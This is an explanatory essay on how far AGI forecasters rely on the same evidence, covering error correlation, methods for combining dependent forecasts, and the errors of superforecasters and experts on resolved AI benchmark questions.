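# Estimating how much information AGI forecasters share before any AGI question resolves

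## What is information overlap among forecasters?

Information overlap is the evidence that forecasts share. Statisticians began studying it because a person who consults ten experts may learn little more than the first one could have told them. The problem also arises with forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means an AI able to do most or all of the intellectual work that people do. Several well-known forecasters now predict dates for AGI that are within a few years of one another. Their agreement is strong support for those dates if they used separate evidence, but if they all relied on the same two or three measurements, their combined forecasts may contain hardly more information than one.

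On Friday evening, two weather forecasters, Anna and Ben, study the same satellite image. The image is their information overlap. Ben also telephones the harbour to ask for the water temperature. That reading is his *private information*, evidence that one forecaster uses and the others do not. Each then makes a *forecast*, a stated expectation about something nobody yet knows, of Saturday's highest temperature. Anna expects 21 degrees and Ben 22, but Saturday reaches only 18. The *error* is the difference between a forecast and what happens, so Anna's error is 3 degrees and Ben's is 4. Both forecasts were too high because a bank of low cloud formed after the satellite had passed. A mistake that all the forecasters in a group share is a *common error*.

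We can't tell much about the pair from a single Saturday, but after a year of daily forecasts we can compute their *error correlation*, a number from -1 to 1 that measures how strongly two forecasters' errors move together across questions. If it is near 1, Ben's forecast is too warm on almost every day that Anna's is. If it is 0, knowing Anna's error doesn't help us guess Ben's. If it is below 0, they tend to miss in opposite directions, so their errors tend to partly cancel when we average their forecasts.

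Overlap raises the error correlation, but so does anything else that affects every forecast. A storm that changes course on Saturday morning throws off both Anna's and Ben's forecasts, even if they shared no evidence. For AGI, the equivalent might be a war that halts chip production or a breakthrough nobody expected. A high error correlation is therefore not enough to show that forecasters' information overlaps.

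### Agreement, copying and shared methods

Two forecasters' information overlaps to the extent that they rely on the same evidence, whether or not their forecasts agree. Anna and Ben might both say 21 degrees because they read the same image, or because Anna read the image, Ben read reports from ships, and both sources were good. Their agreement deserves far more trust in the second case, but the published forecasts are the same in both.

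Forecasters who share all their information can still disagree. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, modelled an expert's opinion as a weighted sum of pieces of evidence, which they call cues, plus random noise. Two experts with identical cues can differ because they weight the cues differently or apply their own weights inconsistently. Broomell and Budescu describe an older experiment at *Time* magazine in which thirteen managers and sales staff used the same five pieces of information to forecast how many advertising pages the magazine would sell in a year. The average correlation between their judgements was only 0.60.

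That 0.60 is a correlation between judgements, not between errors. Two excellent weather forecasters produce highly correlated forecasts because both track the real changes in temperature between July and January, but their errors might still be unrelated. This is why the statistical work on combining experts deals mainly with errors, and why it is hard to apply to AGI forecasts, whose errors can't be measured yet.

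Copying is different from overlap. Suppose Ben never opens the image and takes Anna's 21 degrees from her bulletin. Forecasters often do this in milder forms, by leaning on a colleague they respect instead of judging the evidence themselves, which is usually called *deference*. Copying can look just like overlap in the numbers, but Ben can notice that Anna misread the image only if he reads it himself. Copying also passes along Anna's private information as part of her number, where nobody can inspect it. Collecting each forecast before the forecasters see one another's helps against copying, while only new evidence helps against overlap.

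Forecasters can also overlap by using the same method. Two forecasters in distant towns, each with their own barometer, might both follow the rule that falling pressure means rain. They have no data in common, but they will both be wrong in a season when the rule fails. AGI forecasters who extend a recent trend in a straight line are in a similar position, even if one plots test scores and another plots revenue.

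The US Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has collected economists' predictions since 1968, offers some indirect evidence that forecasters' methods affect how correlated their errors are, separately from the data they use. In *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025) found that these economists' errors are less correlated for inflation than for growth. They suggest that simple models of short-term growth are hard to beat, whereas inflation is more complicated and warrants a wider range of models. They offered this explanation after the fact and did not test it directly, but it fits the fact that these economists mostly read the same official statistics.

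Forecasters' evidence can also overlap when they have no documents in common. In Broomell and Budescu's model, if two noise-free experts each use a single, different cue, the correlation between their judgements equals the correlation between the cues. For example, a second barometer on the same street adds almost no information to the first. Counting the sources that two forecasters share can therefore underestimate how much their information overlaps.

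### What correlated errors do to an average

The usual reason for collecting many forecasts is to average them, in the hope that individual mistakes cancel. How far they cancel depends on the error correlation. Take *n* forecasters whose errors centre on zero and have a typical size (standard deviation) of *s*, and let every pair have the same error correlation *r*. Squaring the sum of their errors gives *n* terms of size *s*², one for each forecaster, and *n*(*n* - 1) terms of size *rs*², from the pairs. Dividing by *n*² and taking the square root gives the standard error of the average:

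standard error = *s* × √(*r* + (1 - *r*)/*n*)

Only the (1 - *r*)/*n* term shrinks as the group grows. Each forecaster's error can be thought of as the sum of a shared error and an individual error. Averaging reduces the individual errors but not the shared one, so the standard error cannot fall below *s*√*r*, however many people join.

Suppose a single forecaster's AGI date is typically off by 6 years. The table shows the standard error of the average forecast in years. The last column shows how many independent forecasters would be as accurate, on average, as twenty correlated ones when their forecasts are averaged.

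| Error correlation *r* | 5 forecasters | 20 forecasters | Unlimited forecasters | Independent equivalent of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 0 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 4.6 | 4.3 | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 5.5 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 1.2 |

If twenty such forecasters give an average of 2034, the range within one standard error is roughly 2033 to 2035 with independent errors. With *r* at 0.8, it is roughly 2029 to 2039. The same twenty forecasts could produce either range, and a government or a company would plan differently for each.

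Winkler (1981), in *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, worked out how to merge several experts' probability distributions while allowing for dependence between them, and found the merged result quite sensitive to how strong the dependence is. The conversion in the table's last column comes from Clemen and Winkler (1985). Their paper, *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to some smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limit on this number tends to be "remarkably low". If every pair among *n* sources has the same correlation *r*, the equivalent number is *n*/(1 + (*n* - 1)*r*), which can never exceed 1/*r*. At a correlation of 0.5, a crowd of any size is therefore equivalent to at most two independent people. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How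 Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, called this result surprising and tried to explain it intuitively. Clemen (1987), in *Combining Overlapping Information*, studied the case most relevant here, in which experts depend on one another because they share information.

Broomell and Budescu credit Robin Hogarth with showing, in 1978, that adding an expert who lowers a panel's average correlation can be more valuable than adding one with a better individual record. An AGI panel may therefore gain more from a moderately good forecaster with unusual evidence than from another excellent forecaster who relies on the same evidence as the current members.

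Correlations of 0.5 and 0.8 are realistic. Using the Survey of Professional Forecasters, Diebold and colleagues estimated that forecasters' errors had correlations of 0.80 to 0.84 for growth, depending on the forecast horizon, and 0.58 to 0.65 for inflation. For growth in the next quarter, averaging fifteen forecasters instead of relying on one reduces the typical error by only about 10 per cent. Diebold and colleagues attribute the correlation to overlapping information, but their figures cannot separate overlap from surprises that hit every economist at once. How much of the correlation comes from shared evidence therefore remains unknown.

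Real forecasters differ in accuracy and in how strongly their errors correlate. Diebold and colleagues proved that the formula still gives the exact mean squared error, averaged over all groups of a given size, if *s*² is the average error variance and *r* is the average covariance divided by that variance. The assumption that errors centre on zero is more fragile. If a whole field habitually expects slower progress than occurs, that bias adds to the standard error, and averaging more forecasts does not remove it. The value of *r* for AGI forecasts is unknown, and no one can determine it from the forecasts alone before a question resolves.

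### The forecasting groups and their definitions

A few groups produce or inform most of the forecasts at issue. Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts submitted by the public. The Forecasting Research Institute runs more formal studies. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), subject experts and superforecasters (people with very accurate records in earlier geopolitical tournaments) estimated threats to humanity, including AI. Since June 2025, the institute has also regularly surveyed more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public about AI through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The AI Futures Project is a small research group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*. It builds a quantitative model of AI progress and revises its forecast dates every few months.

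METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) matters here mainly as a source of data. Its *Progress Report* (2025) describes its work measuring how well AI systems act on their own and how far they can automate AI research. Its best-known measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task that an AI completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The AI Futures Project originally used time horizons to set the level of progress its model required for full coding automation. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted to "huge weaknesses" in that approach and added two other inputs, the speed-up that AI gives to programmers and AI companies' revenue. METR's numbers also reach many other forecasters. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) collected reactions from a series of people who were reconsidering their dates after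 a METR report in the autumn of 2026. These people were responding to the same evidence, as Anna and Ben were with the satellite image.

Readers need to check which event each of these dates refers to before comparing them. In October 2026, Metaculus's combined forecast was September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI and November 2030, about three years later, for the first "general" AI. The general question has four conditions. One, as worded in Manifold's prediction-market copy of the question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, is that the system must reliably pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges are trying to expose it. Another condition covers robotics. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, objects that the definition is too strict, because robots lag behind other AI, and also too loose, because a system could meet it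 and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

The AI Futures Project defines its main milestones by what a company would do, without using the word AGI. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the "Automated Coder" arrives when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. The more demanding "Superhuman AI Researcher" arrives when a company would prefer its automated researchers, with no humans, to a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that milestone in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Metaculus's forecast for weakly general AI is September 2027, but the similar dates do not mean the forecasts agree, because a weakly general system could exist for years before any company dismissed its researchers.

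Wording alone can move a date by decades. In a 2023 survey that 80,000 Hours reviews, thousands of published AI researchers gave a 25 per cent chance that AI would do every task better or more cheaply than people by the early 2030s. The same survey put the chance of all occupations being automated by 2079 at 20 per cent, even though occupations consist almost entirely of tasks. In one of LEAP's early rounds, panellists estimated what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that the world most resembled a scenario of rapid AI progress, rather than estimating a date.

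The XPT superforecasters and the Metaculus forecasters used the same definition of AGI, so their dates can be compared. The superforecasters' median answer gave a 25 per cent chance of AGI by the late 2040s, while Metaculus, in February 2026, gave the same chance by 2029. But the superforecasters answered in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, so part of the gap of nearly twenty years comes from the difference in what information was available.

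## Why can the overlap not be read off unresolved AGI forecasts?

Once questions have resolved, anyone with the forecasts can calculate how their errors correlate. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three language models forecast 568 questions with known answers, and the mean correlation between their errors was 0.77. The usual range for members of a human crowd is 0.1 to 0.3, though the professional economists were closer to the language models. Errors in AGI forecasts can't yet be calculated because there are no outcomes to compare them with, so any estimate of the overlap has to come from the forecasts alone.

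### What the spread of forecasts leaves out

Think of each forecaster's AGI date as a sum of three parts:

forecast = truth + common error + individual error

The truth and the common error are the same for everyone, so subtracting Ben's date from Anna's leaves only the difference between their individual errors. The spread of the forecasts (their standard deviation around the group's average) therefore depends only on the individual errors. Recruiting more forecasters doesn't help, because no calculation could split their average into the truth and the common error.

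Suppose a large group's dates average 2034, with a standard deviation of 4 years. These forecasts fit an error correlation of 0 and one of 0.8 equally well. If the forecasters have no common error, the correlation is 0 and 2034 is almost exactly right. If their common error is typically 8 years, each forecaster's error has a variance of 64 from the common part and 16 from the individual part. The correlation is the common part's share of the total variance, 64/80 = 0.8, and AGI could easily arrive in 2042.

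The spread of the forecasts fixes only the product *s*²(1 - *r*), where *s* is the typical size of one forecaster's error and *r* is the error correlation, so it can't determine *r* on its own. Here the product is 16, which fits an *s* of 4 years with *r* at 0, 8.9 years with *r* at 0.8, or 12.6 years with *r* at 0.9.

Comparing forecasters across several questions reveals a little more. If Anna's and Ben's dates stay close together on every question while a third forecaster's dates vary relative to theirs, Anna and Ben probably have something in common that the third lacks. But adding the same error to all three forecasts leaves the differences between them unchanged, so these comparisons can suggest which pairs are more alike but can't show how much the whole group shares.

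Forecasters' own statements of uncertainty give only their opinion of how much error they share. Lahiri and Sheng (2010), in *Measuring forecast uncertainty by disagreement*, showed that the uncertainty of a combined forecast equals the disagreement among the forecasters plus the variability they perceive in future shocks that will affect them all. In the example above, if each forecaster puts a standard deviation of 8.9 years around their date, subtracting the disagreement of 16 from the total variance of 80 leaves a common variance of 64. But people who share a mistaken view of AI progress may also share a mistaken view of how wrong they could be. Lahiri and Sheng also concluded that disagreement's reliability as a guide to uncertainty depends on how stable the environment is and how far ahead the forecasts look. Both conditions are poor for AGI forecasts, which look years ahead in a field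 that changes month by month.

Corrada-Emmanuel (2024), in *Algebraic Evaluation Theorems*, proved that the yes-or-no decisions of three jurors are enough to narrow their accuracy to two possibilities, even without an answer key. The proof assumes that the jurors err independently, so it can't be used to test whether they do.

Probabilities have the same problem as dates. In *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014) imagined a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws one at random, and two forecasters each see a flip of it land heads. Each correctly puts the probability that it is the two-headed coin at 2/3. If they watched the same flip, their combined evidence is one head, which still supports 2/3. If they watched separate flips, their combined evidence is two heads, which supports 4/5. Both forecasters say 2/3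 in either case, so someone who hears only their answers can't know which combined figure is right.

### Forecasts as partial information

Repeating the coin game can show whether two forecasters watched the same flip. With a fresh draw from the basket each round, two forecasters who watch the same flip always give the same answer, while two who watch separate flips disagree in about a quarter of the rounds. *Partial Information Framework* (Satopää, Jensen and colleagues, 2015) uses this idea to build a general method, which is the main attempt to measure information overlap without using outcomes.

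The method assumes that forecasters are *calibrated* and have a *common prior*. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70 per cent chance, about 70 per cent of them happen, and when she guesses that people weigh 80 kilos, their weights average 80 kilos. Forecasters with a common prior start from the same expectation before seeing any particular evidence and would draw the same conclusion from the same evidence. Under these assumptions, two forecasts can differ only because the forecasters used different information.

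Satopää and colleagues' Proposition 2.2 shows that Anna's forecast *X*₁ and Ben's forecast *X*₂ must both have the same long-run average as the outcome *Y*. This is because a calibrated forecaster is neither too high nor too low overall.

The variance of a person's forecasts across many questions indicates how much information she uses. A forecaster with no evidence gives the prior expectation every time, so the variance is 0. If she knew everything, she would always give the outcome itself, and her forecasts would vary as much as *Y* does. Everyone else falls in between, and learning more never lowers the variance.

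*Covariance* measures how far two quantities move together, in the same units as variance. Suppose Anna knows everything Ben knows and more. Her forecast equals his plus an adjustment for what only she knows. If Ben is calibrated, that adjustment can't be correlated with his forecast, because his forecasts would then be off in a predictable direction. The covariance of their forecasts is therefore the variance of Ben's, which measures all of his information. By the same reasoning, with the outcome in place of Anna's forecast, the covariance of any calibrated forecast with the outcome equals the forecast's variance. When each forecaster knows something the other doesn't, Satopää and colleagues interpret the covariance of their forecasts as the amount of information they share.

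In the coin game, each forecaster says 2/3 after a head and 0 after a tail, and these forecasts have a variance of 1/12. If both forecasters watch the same flip, the covariance is also 1/12. If they watch separate flips, it is 1/36, which is still positive because both flips come from the same coin and give some of the same information about it. The covariance therefore includes overlap between separate sources, such as the two barometers on one street. It can also be negative. Satopää and colleagues give the example of two forecasters who each know the voting preferences of one of two opposed political groups. Each has useful evidence about the total vote, but their forecasts tend to move in opposite directions.

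Estimating the covariance between two people's forecasts requires more than one question, though none of the questions has to resolve. A single question gives one forecast per person, and a covariance can't be computed from one pair of numbers. Satopää and colleagues therefore assume that the forecasters answer at least two related questions. Two is the minimum, and with only two the estimated correlation would nearly always be exactly 1 or -1, because any two points lie on a straight line.

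One way to combine the forecasts is to treat each outcome as the sum of many small pieces of information, of which each forecaster sees some. The combined forecast then gives less weight to forecasters whose information duplicates other people's and more to those who have information others lack.

### Tests on world events and body weights

Satopää and colleagues tried this on two datasets, using the outcomes only to score the results. The first came from the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of people to forecast international events in a tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored. The study used the latest probability that each of the hundred most active forecasters gave for each event within a given period before the question was due to resolve. Compared with the best of four simple averages and medians, the new method reduced the typical error by about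 2 per cent at 90 to 120 days before that date, 17 per cent at 60 to 90 days and 21 per cent at 30 to 60 days.

The estimates also matched some facts about the forecasters that Satopää and colleagues had not used in the calculation. On a scale of information from 0 to 1, superforecasters averaged 0.80, compared with 0.50 for members of ordinary teams and 0.47 for people working alone. Among the five most active forecasters, the only two on the same team had a relatively high overlap.

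The second test used guesses from a psychology experiment in which 416 students estimated the weights of 20 people from photographs. Everyone had the same photographs, so the students could differ only in which features they used. The estimated diversity of information was much lower than in the tournament. Satopää and colleagues' method still beat the average and the median in groups of more than ten students.

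These results are good evidence that covariances contain usable information about overlap, but they are less encouraging for AGI forecasts, which often look ahead by years. The advantage almost disappeared for forecasts made three or four months before resolution, when, as Satopää and colleagues note, forecasters were probably less well calibrated and knew less as a group. The method also treats more extreme probabilities as a sign that a forecaster has more information. That suited the superforecasters, whose records justified their confidence, but confident AGI forecasters have no such record.

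### Overlap and error correlation are different quantities

Even a perfect measurement of overlap would not give the error correlation. Anna's error is *X*₁ - *Y* and Ben's is *X*₂ - *Y*. Multiplying out the covariance of the two errors gives:

Cov(*X*₁, *X*₂) - Cov(*X*₁, *Y*) - Cov(*X*₂, *Y*) + Var(*Y*)

If both are calibrated, each forecast's covariance with *Y* equals its own variance, so this becomes:

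error covariance = Cov(*X*₁, *X*₂) - Var(*X*₁) - Var(*X*₂) + Var(*Y*)

The same steps give each forecaster's error variance as Var(*Y*) - Var(*X*), which is whatever that forecaster did not know.

Let Var(*Y*) be 1 and each forecast's variance 0.3, so that each forecaster knows 30 per cent of what there is to know. If their information doesn't overlap, the error covariance is 0 - 0.3 - 0.3 + 1 = 0.4. Each error variance is 0.7, so the error correlation is 0.4/0.7 = 0.57. The errors are correlated because both include the 40 per cent that neither forecaster knows. With an overlap of 0.2, the error correlation rises to 0.86. By this arithmetic, the correlations of about 0.6 between economists' inflation errors are compatible with no overlap.

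The answer also depends heavily on Var(*Y*), the total amount there is to know. The table shows the error correlation for three values of Var(*Y*), with both forecast variances fixed at 0.3.

| Overlap (covariance of the forecasts) | Var(*Y*) = 0.6 | Var(*Y*) = 1 | Var(*Y*) = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

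Without outcomes, Var(*Y*) has to be assumed. In the weight test, Satopää and colleagues assumed that the variances of the students' guesses were spread evenly between 0 and Var(*Y*). With 416 students, this puts Var(*Y*) barely above the variance of the most variable student's guesses, which implies that someone in the group could tell people's weights almost exactly from a photograph. It would be implausible to assume that any forecaster knows AGI dates that well. With yes-or-no questions, forecasters' confidence can replace this assumption, because a calibrated person who often says 2 or 98 per cent must know most of what matters to the outcome, but the estimate then depends on the forecasters being calibrated.

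Overlap also has a different use from error correlation. It determines what the combined forecast should be, whereas error correlation determines how far to trust a simple average. Suppose Anna and Ben both initially expected AGI in 2045, and the evidence each saw moved them to 2040. If they saw the same evidence, the combined forecast should stay at 2040. If their evidence was entirely separate, the two shifts add up in the simplest version of the model, and the combined forecast should be 2035, earlier than either of them said.

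A simple average would be 2040 in both cases. Satopää and Ungar (2015) proved in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* that a weighted average of differing calibrated forecasts is never calibrated, because it stays too close to the starting expectation. With the figures above and no overlap, averaging leaves an error variance of 0.55, while adding the two forecasters' shifts from the starting expectation leaves 0.40. A reader who knew that several AGI forecasters had separate evidence might therefore want to trust their average date more and also adjust it further from the starting expectation.

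### Calibration when nothing has resolved

Researchers have found that meteorologists, bookmakers and experienced tournament bridge players are well calibrated. They make many similar forecasts and soon find out whether they were right. AGI forecasters have had no such feedback on AGI dates.

Calibration is a property of many forecasts, and the arrival of AGI is a single event. Forecasts can fail through bias, which pushes them in a consistent direction, or through noise, which is variation unrelated to the outcome. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, describe separating the two in forecasts of a single event as "difficult, arguably impossible".

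Noise can give forecasts the same variance and covariance that information would. In one of their examples, a researcher tosses a fair coin twice, and forecasters give the probability of two heads. A forecaster who learns the first toss says 0.5 after a head and 0 after a tail. Another forecaster follows the same rule but has mistaken an unrelated toss for the first one. Both sets of answers have a variance of 0.0625, but the second forecaster has no information about the researcher's two tosses. If two people rely on the same unrelated toss, the covariance of their answers is also 0.0625, and a method that presumes calibration would count it as shared information. The same error would occur if AGI forecasters all relied on a trend with no bearing on AGI.

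The Good Judgment Project's forecasters were not fully calibrated. Satopää and colleagues fitted a model with separate terms for bias, information and noise, and found that leaving out either bias or noise made the fit worse. Untrained forecasters tended to overestimate the chance that the status quo would change. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found that simple averaging improves accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise. The covariance method still did better than averaging on this tournament's data, but these findings make it hard to treat every difference between forecasters as a difference in information.

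*Regularized Aggregation of One-Off Probability Predictions* handles the problem for single questions by treating disagreement beyond what differing evidence would explain as noise. On tournament data, this gave more accurate combined forecasts than simple averaging. However, the method can't detect a mistake that every forecaster makes, because a shared mistake causes no disagreement.

A bias that all forecasters share is even worse for the covariance method. If every AGI forecaster is ten years too late on every question, the covariances don't change, because computing a covariance subtracts each forecaster's average. If the common error varies from question to question, it raises every covariance and looks like information. Because the truth and the common error can't be separated, the framework assumes that forecasters are calibrated, which rules out both cases. However, resolved AI questions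 give some reason to think that forecasters in this field do share a bias.

### The starting point and the number of questions

The common prior is supposed to contain the basic information that all forecasters have. Nobody can observe it, so Satopää and colleagues estimated it from the forecasts. In the weight test, their first estimate of the prior for each photograph was the students' average guess. Anything that all the students noticed, such as that the picture showed a child, went into the prior and largely dropped out of the measured overlap. Doing the same with AGI forecasts would remove from the measured overlap the evidence that everyone uses, including METR's time horizons if all the forecasters rely on them.

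Their calculation for the tournament avoided this step but assumed that the starting points were roughly equal across events. That assumption doesn't hold for AGI milestones, because forecasters generally put demanding milestones later than easy ones. Their dates would therefore get later together as the milestones got harder, even if the definitions were the only evidence they shared.

AGI forecasters also probably don't share a prior. One might start from how long past technologies took to mature and another from how quickly computing power has grown. They could then forecast different dates from identical evidence, or agree on a date despite having different evidence.

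The need for several questions is the biggest problem. The Good Judgment Project asked about bond yields, the Syrian civil war, Arctic sea ice and Ebola. Satopää and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.12 between forecasts of different events. The groups they compared had each answered between 87 and 191 questions. In a simulation, their estimates became steadily more precise as the number of questions rose from 10 to 200.

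Answers to AGI questions mostly depend on how fast AI progresses overall. A forecaster who expects fast progress gives early dates for all four milestones: weakly general AI, general AI, the Automated Coder and the Superhuman AI Researcher. The covariance calculation subtracts each forecaster's average across the four, which removes their view of overall speed and leaves their opinions about the gaps between milestones, such as how long robots will lag behind software. The covariance therefore would not show whether two forecasters took their view of overall speed from the same chart.

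### Different readings of the same evidence

The framework's common prior also excludes disagreement between people who interpret the same evidence differently. Hong and Page (2009), in *Interpreted and generated signals*, based a rival account of why forecasts differ on this kind of disagreement. A *generated signal* is an imprecise measurement of the outcome, like the reading of a cheap thermometer. Two thermometers in one room can err independently. An *interpreted signal* is a prediction based on selected features of a situation. In an example from *The Structure of Signals* (Wellman, Hong and Page, 2012), one person might judge a car's value by its age and mileage, while another goes by its type and condition.

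AGI forecasters choose among test scores, revenue, computing power and their own experience with AI systems, and each builds a prediction from the evidence they chose. Their forecasts are much more like judgements about a car than like thermometer readings, because no instrument gives a slightly noisy measurement of when AGI will arrive.

Many statistical methods assume that forecasters' signals are independent once the outcome is fixed. For interpreted signals, that is almost never true. Wellman and colleagues explain that yes-or-no signals can be independent in this way for essentially one relationship between the features and the outcome, and only if each forecaster sees every feature except one, with a different feature missing for each. They call this "a very unrealistic case".

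Hong and Page also showed that when interpreted signals are independent of one another, their correctness is negatively correlated. Suppose Anna and Ben each say yes half the time, and neither's answer helps to predict the other's. They disagree on half the questions, so exactly one of them is right half the time, which is more often than if their mistakes were independent. The earlier pair each know 30 per cent of what matters and share nothing. If they now say only whether the outcome will be above or below its expected value, and all the quantities follow a normal distribution, each is right about 68 per cent of the time. Both are right 43 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent if their mistakes were independent. But the errors in their numerical forecasts had a correlation of 0.57. Two forecasters' errors can therefore be positively correlated when they forecast a year and negatively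 correlated when they answer yes or no about a given year.

Satopää and colleagues can accommodate part of this account, because their framework treats choosing different features as using different information, but they can't accommodate two people who weigh the same features differently. They write that each forecaster could in principle have a separate probability model describing how that person interprets evidence, but that eliciting those models is hardly possible in practice, so they assume a common one. Their weight test can't show whether that assumption was right, because the students who guessed differently may have looked at different parts of the photograph or drawn different conclusions from the same parts.

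Two AGI forecasters may both rely on METR's time horizons. One extends the trend, while the other discounts it because the test tasks are tidier than real jobs. Their dates could be many years apart although their evidence is identical, so a method that attributes every difference to information would underestimate their overlap. If METR then found a flaw in its measurements, both would have to reconsider. An analyst can't detect that dependence from the forecasts alone and needs some further observation, such as what each forecaster cites or expects the others to say.

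## Do resolved AI questions show who errs together?

No AGI question has resolved, but forecasters have also predicted test scores, company revenues and the year in which an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and many of these narrower questions have resolved. Errors on them are the closest available substitute for errors on AGI dates, because the same people were forecasting the same field. If Anna's and Ben's errors on these questions rise and fall together, they may have relied on the same evidence, and they may rely on it again when they forecast AGI.

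### From errors to a correlation

The calculation needs questions that both forecasters answered at about the same time, because a later forecaster has seen more evidence. On FrontierMath, for example, a set of very hard mathematics problems with checkable answers, the best score was 2 per cent until OpenAI reported 24 per cent for its model o3 at the end of 2024. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, that was already above the median forecast people had given for the end of 2025, and people who answered after o3 gave much higher forecasts. Comparing an early respondent's error with a late respondent's would mostly measure the effect of seeing o3's score.

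The sign of an error also has to mean the same thing on every question. On some tests, a lower number means a better model. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reversed these tests when scoring 69 resolved AI questions, so that a forecast that was too high always meant expecting too much progress.

The errors need a common scale, since a miss of 20 percentage points on a test can't be compared with a miss of $10 billion in revenue. One solution is to record where the outcome fell in the forecaster's own range. If Anna gave a 90 per cent chance that the best score would be below 60, and it turns out to be 60, the outcome is at her 90th percentile. Percentiles work for any unit, but forecasters have to state a range, not just a single number.

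The last step is to separate the average error from the movement around it. If *e*₁ and *e*₂ are Anna's and Ben's errors on the same questions, then:

average of (*e*₁ × *e*₂) = (average of *e*₁) × (average of *e*₂) + covariance of *e*₁ and *e*₂

The product of the averages is large when both forecasters lean the same way on most questions. The covariance is positive when Ben's error tends to be above his average on the questions where Anna's is above hers. An error correlation uses only the covariance, so it leaves out any lean the forecasters share. That lean may matter more for AGI dates, because averaging more forecasts can't remove it.

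On yes-or-no questions, forecasters' errors can be correlated even if the forecasters share no evidence. Suppose Anna gives every event a 30 per cent chance and Ben gives every event 40 per cent. When an event happens, their errors are -0.7 and -0.6, and when it doesn't, they are 0.3 and 0.4. These errors have a correlation of exactly 1 because only the outcomes vary. Questions with numerical answers are less prone to this problem, provided that the forecasters' answers vary enough.

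### Seed questions in expert panels

Risk analysts have measured dependence between experts in this way for years, usually with Roger Cooke's Classical Model, which they apply to problems such as volcanic hazards and melting ice sheets. Before the experts judge the quantity of interest, they answer *seed questions* from their own field, to which only the analyst knows the answers. For each one, an expert gives a median and a range that should contain the truth 90 per cent of the time. The seed questions were meant for weighting the experts, but analysts can also use the answers to see which experts err together.

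Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, analysed 40 panels with a total of 698 experts and 586 questions. Each panel had at least ten experts and ten seed questions. Cooke found the percentile at which each true answer fell in each expert's distribution and correlated these percentiles across questions. The average correlation between experts was 0.39. If errors in AGI dates had the same correlation, a crowd of any size would be equivalent to fewer than three independent forecasters.

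The experts were much more alike in where they placed their medians than in whether their ranges contained the true value. Agreement within a panel also did not predict the panel's accuracy. Experts who agreed with their colleagues tended to do better in accurate panels and worse in inaccurate ones, but nobody could have known which kind of panel it was without the answers.

The choice of scale also matters. When Cooke expressed errors as percentages of the true value, a few were so large that the average kept growing as he added more forecasts. In one case the panel's average differed from the truth by eight orders of magnitude. A correlation between raw errors like these could depend almost entirely on one question.

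In *An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts*, Wilson (2017) examined every study in the database that Cooke's group maintains at Delft. Dependence between experts was more common than dependence among one expert's answers. When experts did err together, statistical models that allowed for it produced better forecasts than models that treated the experts as independent. This suggests that even rough estimates of dependence from a modest number of questions can be useful for AGI forecasting. However, analysts choose seed questions to resemble the quantity they care about, and the resolved AI questions were not chosen for how closely errors on them would resemble errors on AGI dates.

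### Four surprises in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The XPT gives a direct comparison between superforecasters and subject experts. Its 169 participants forecast 172 questions in 2022, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 that have resolved. Four of these concern how well AI would do on a demanding test, and AI did better than either group expected on all four. The tests were MATH (competition problems for school pupils), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic subjects), QuALITY (questions about long passages of text) and the mathematical olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

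The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened. The *residual* is the group's error on a question minus its average error over all four questions, in percentage points.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts | Superforecasters' residual | Experts' residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | -0.4 | -3.2 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% | -2.5 | 0.4 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 10.4 | 18.9 |
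| Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% | -7.4 | -16.0 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 0 | 0 |

The two columns of residuals have a correlation of 0.97, which is very weak evidence that the groups share their information. With four questions, the usual 95 per cent interval around 0.97 runs from about 0.13 to above 0.99. And because all four outcomes count as 100 per cent, each error is the probability minus 100. Subtracting the same number from every forecast doesn't change a correlation, so 0.97 is also the correlation between the forecasts themselves. Both groups thought the QuALITY result was the most likely of the four and olympiad gold the least likely, but two excellent forecasters with separate evidence might well have agreed about that.

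Both groups thought all four results unlikely, and this accounts for about 99 per cent of their shared error. With errors measured as fractions, the average product of the two groups' errors is 0.688. The product of their average errors contributes 0.680 of this, and the covariance contributes 0.008. The correlation of 0.97 therefore describes only about 1 per cent of the shared error.

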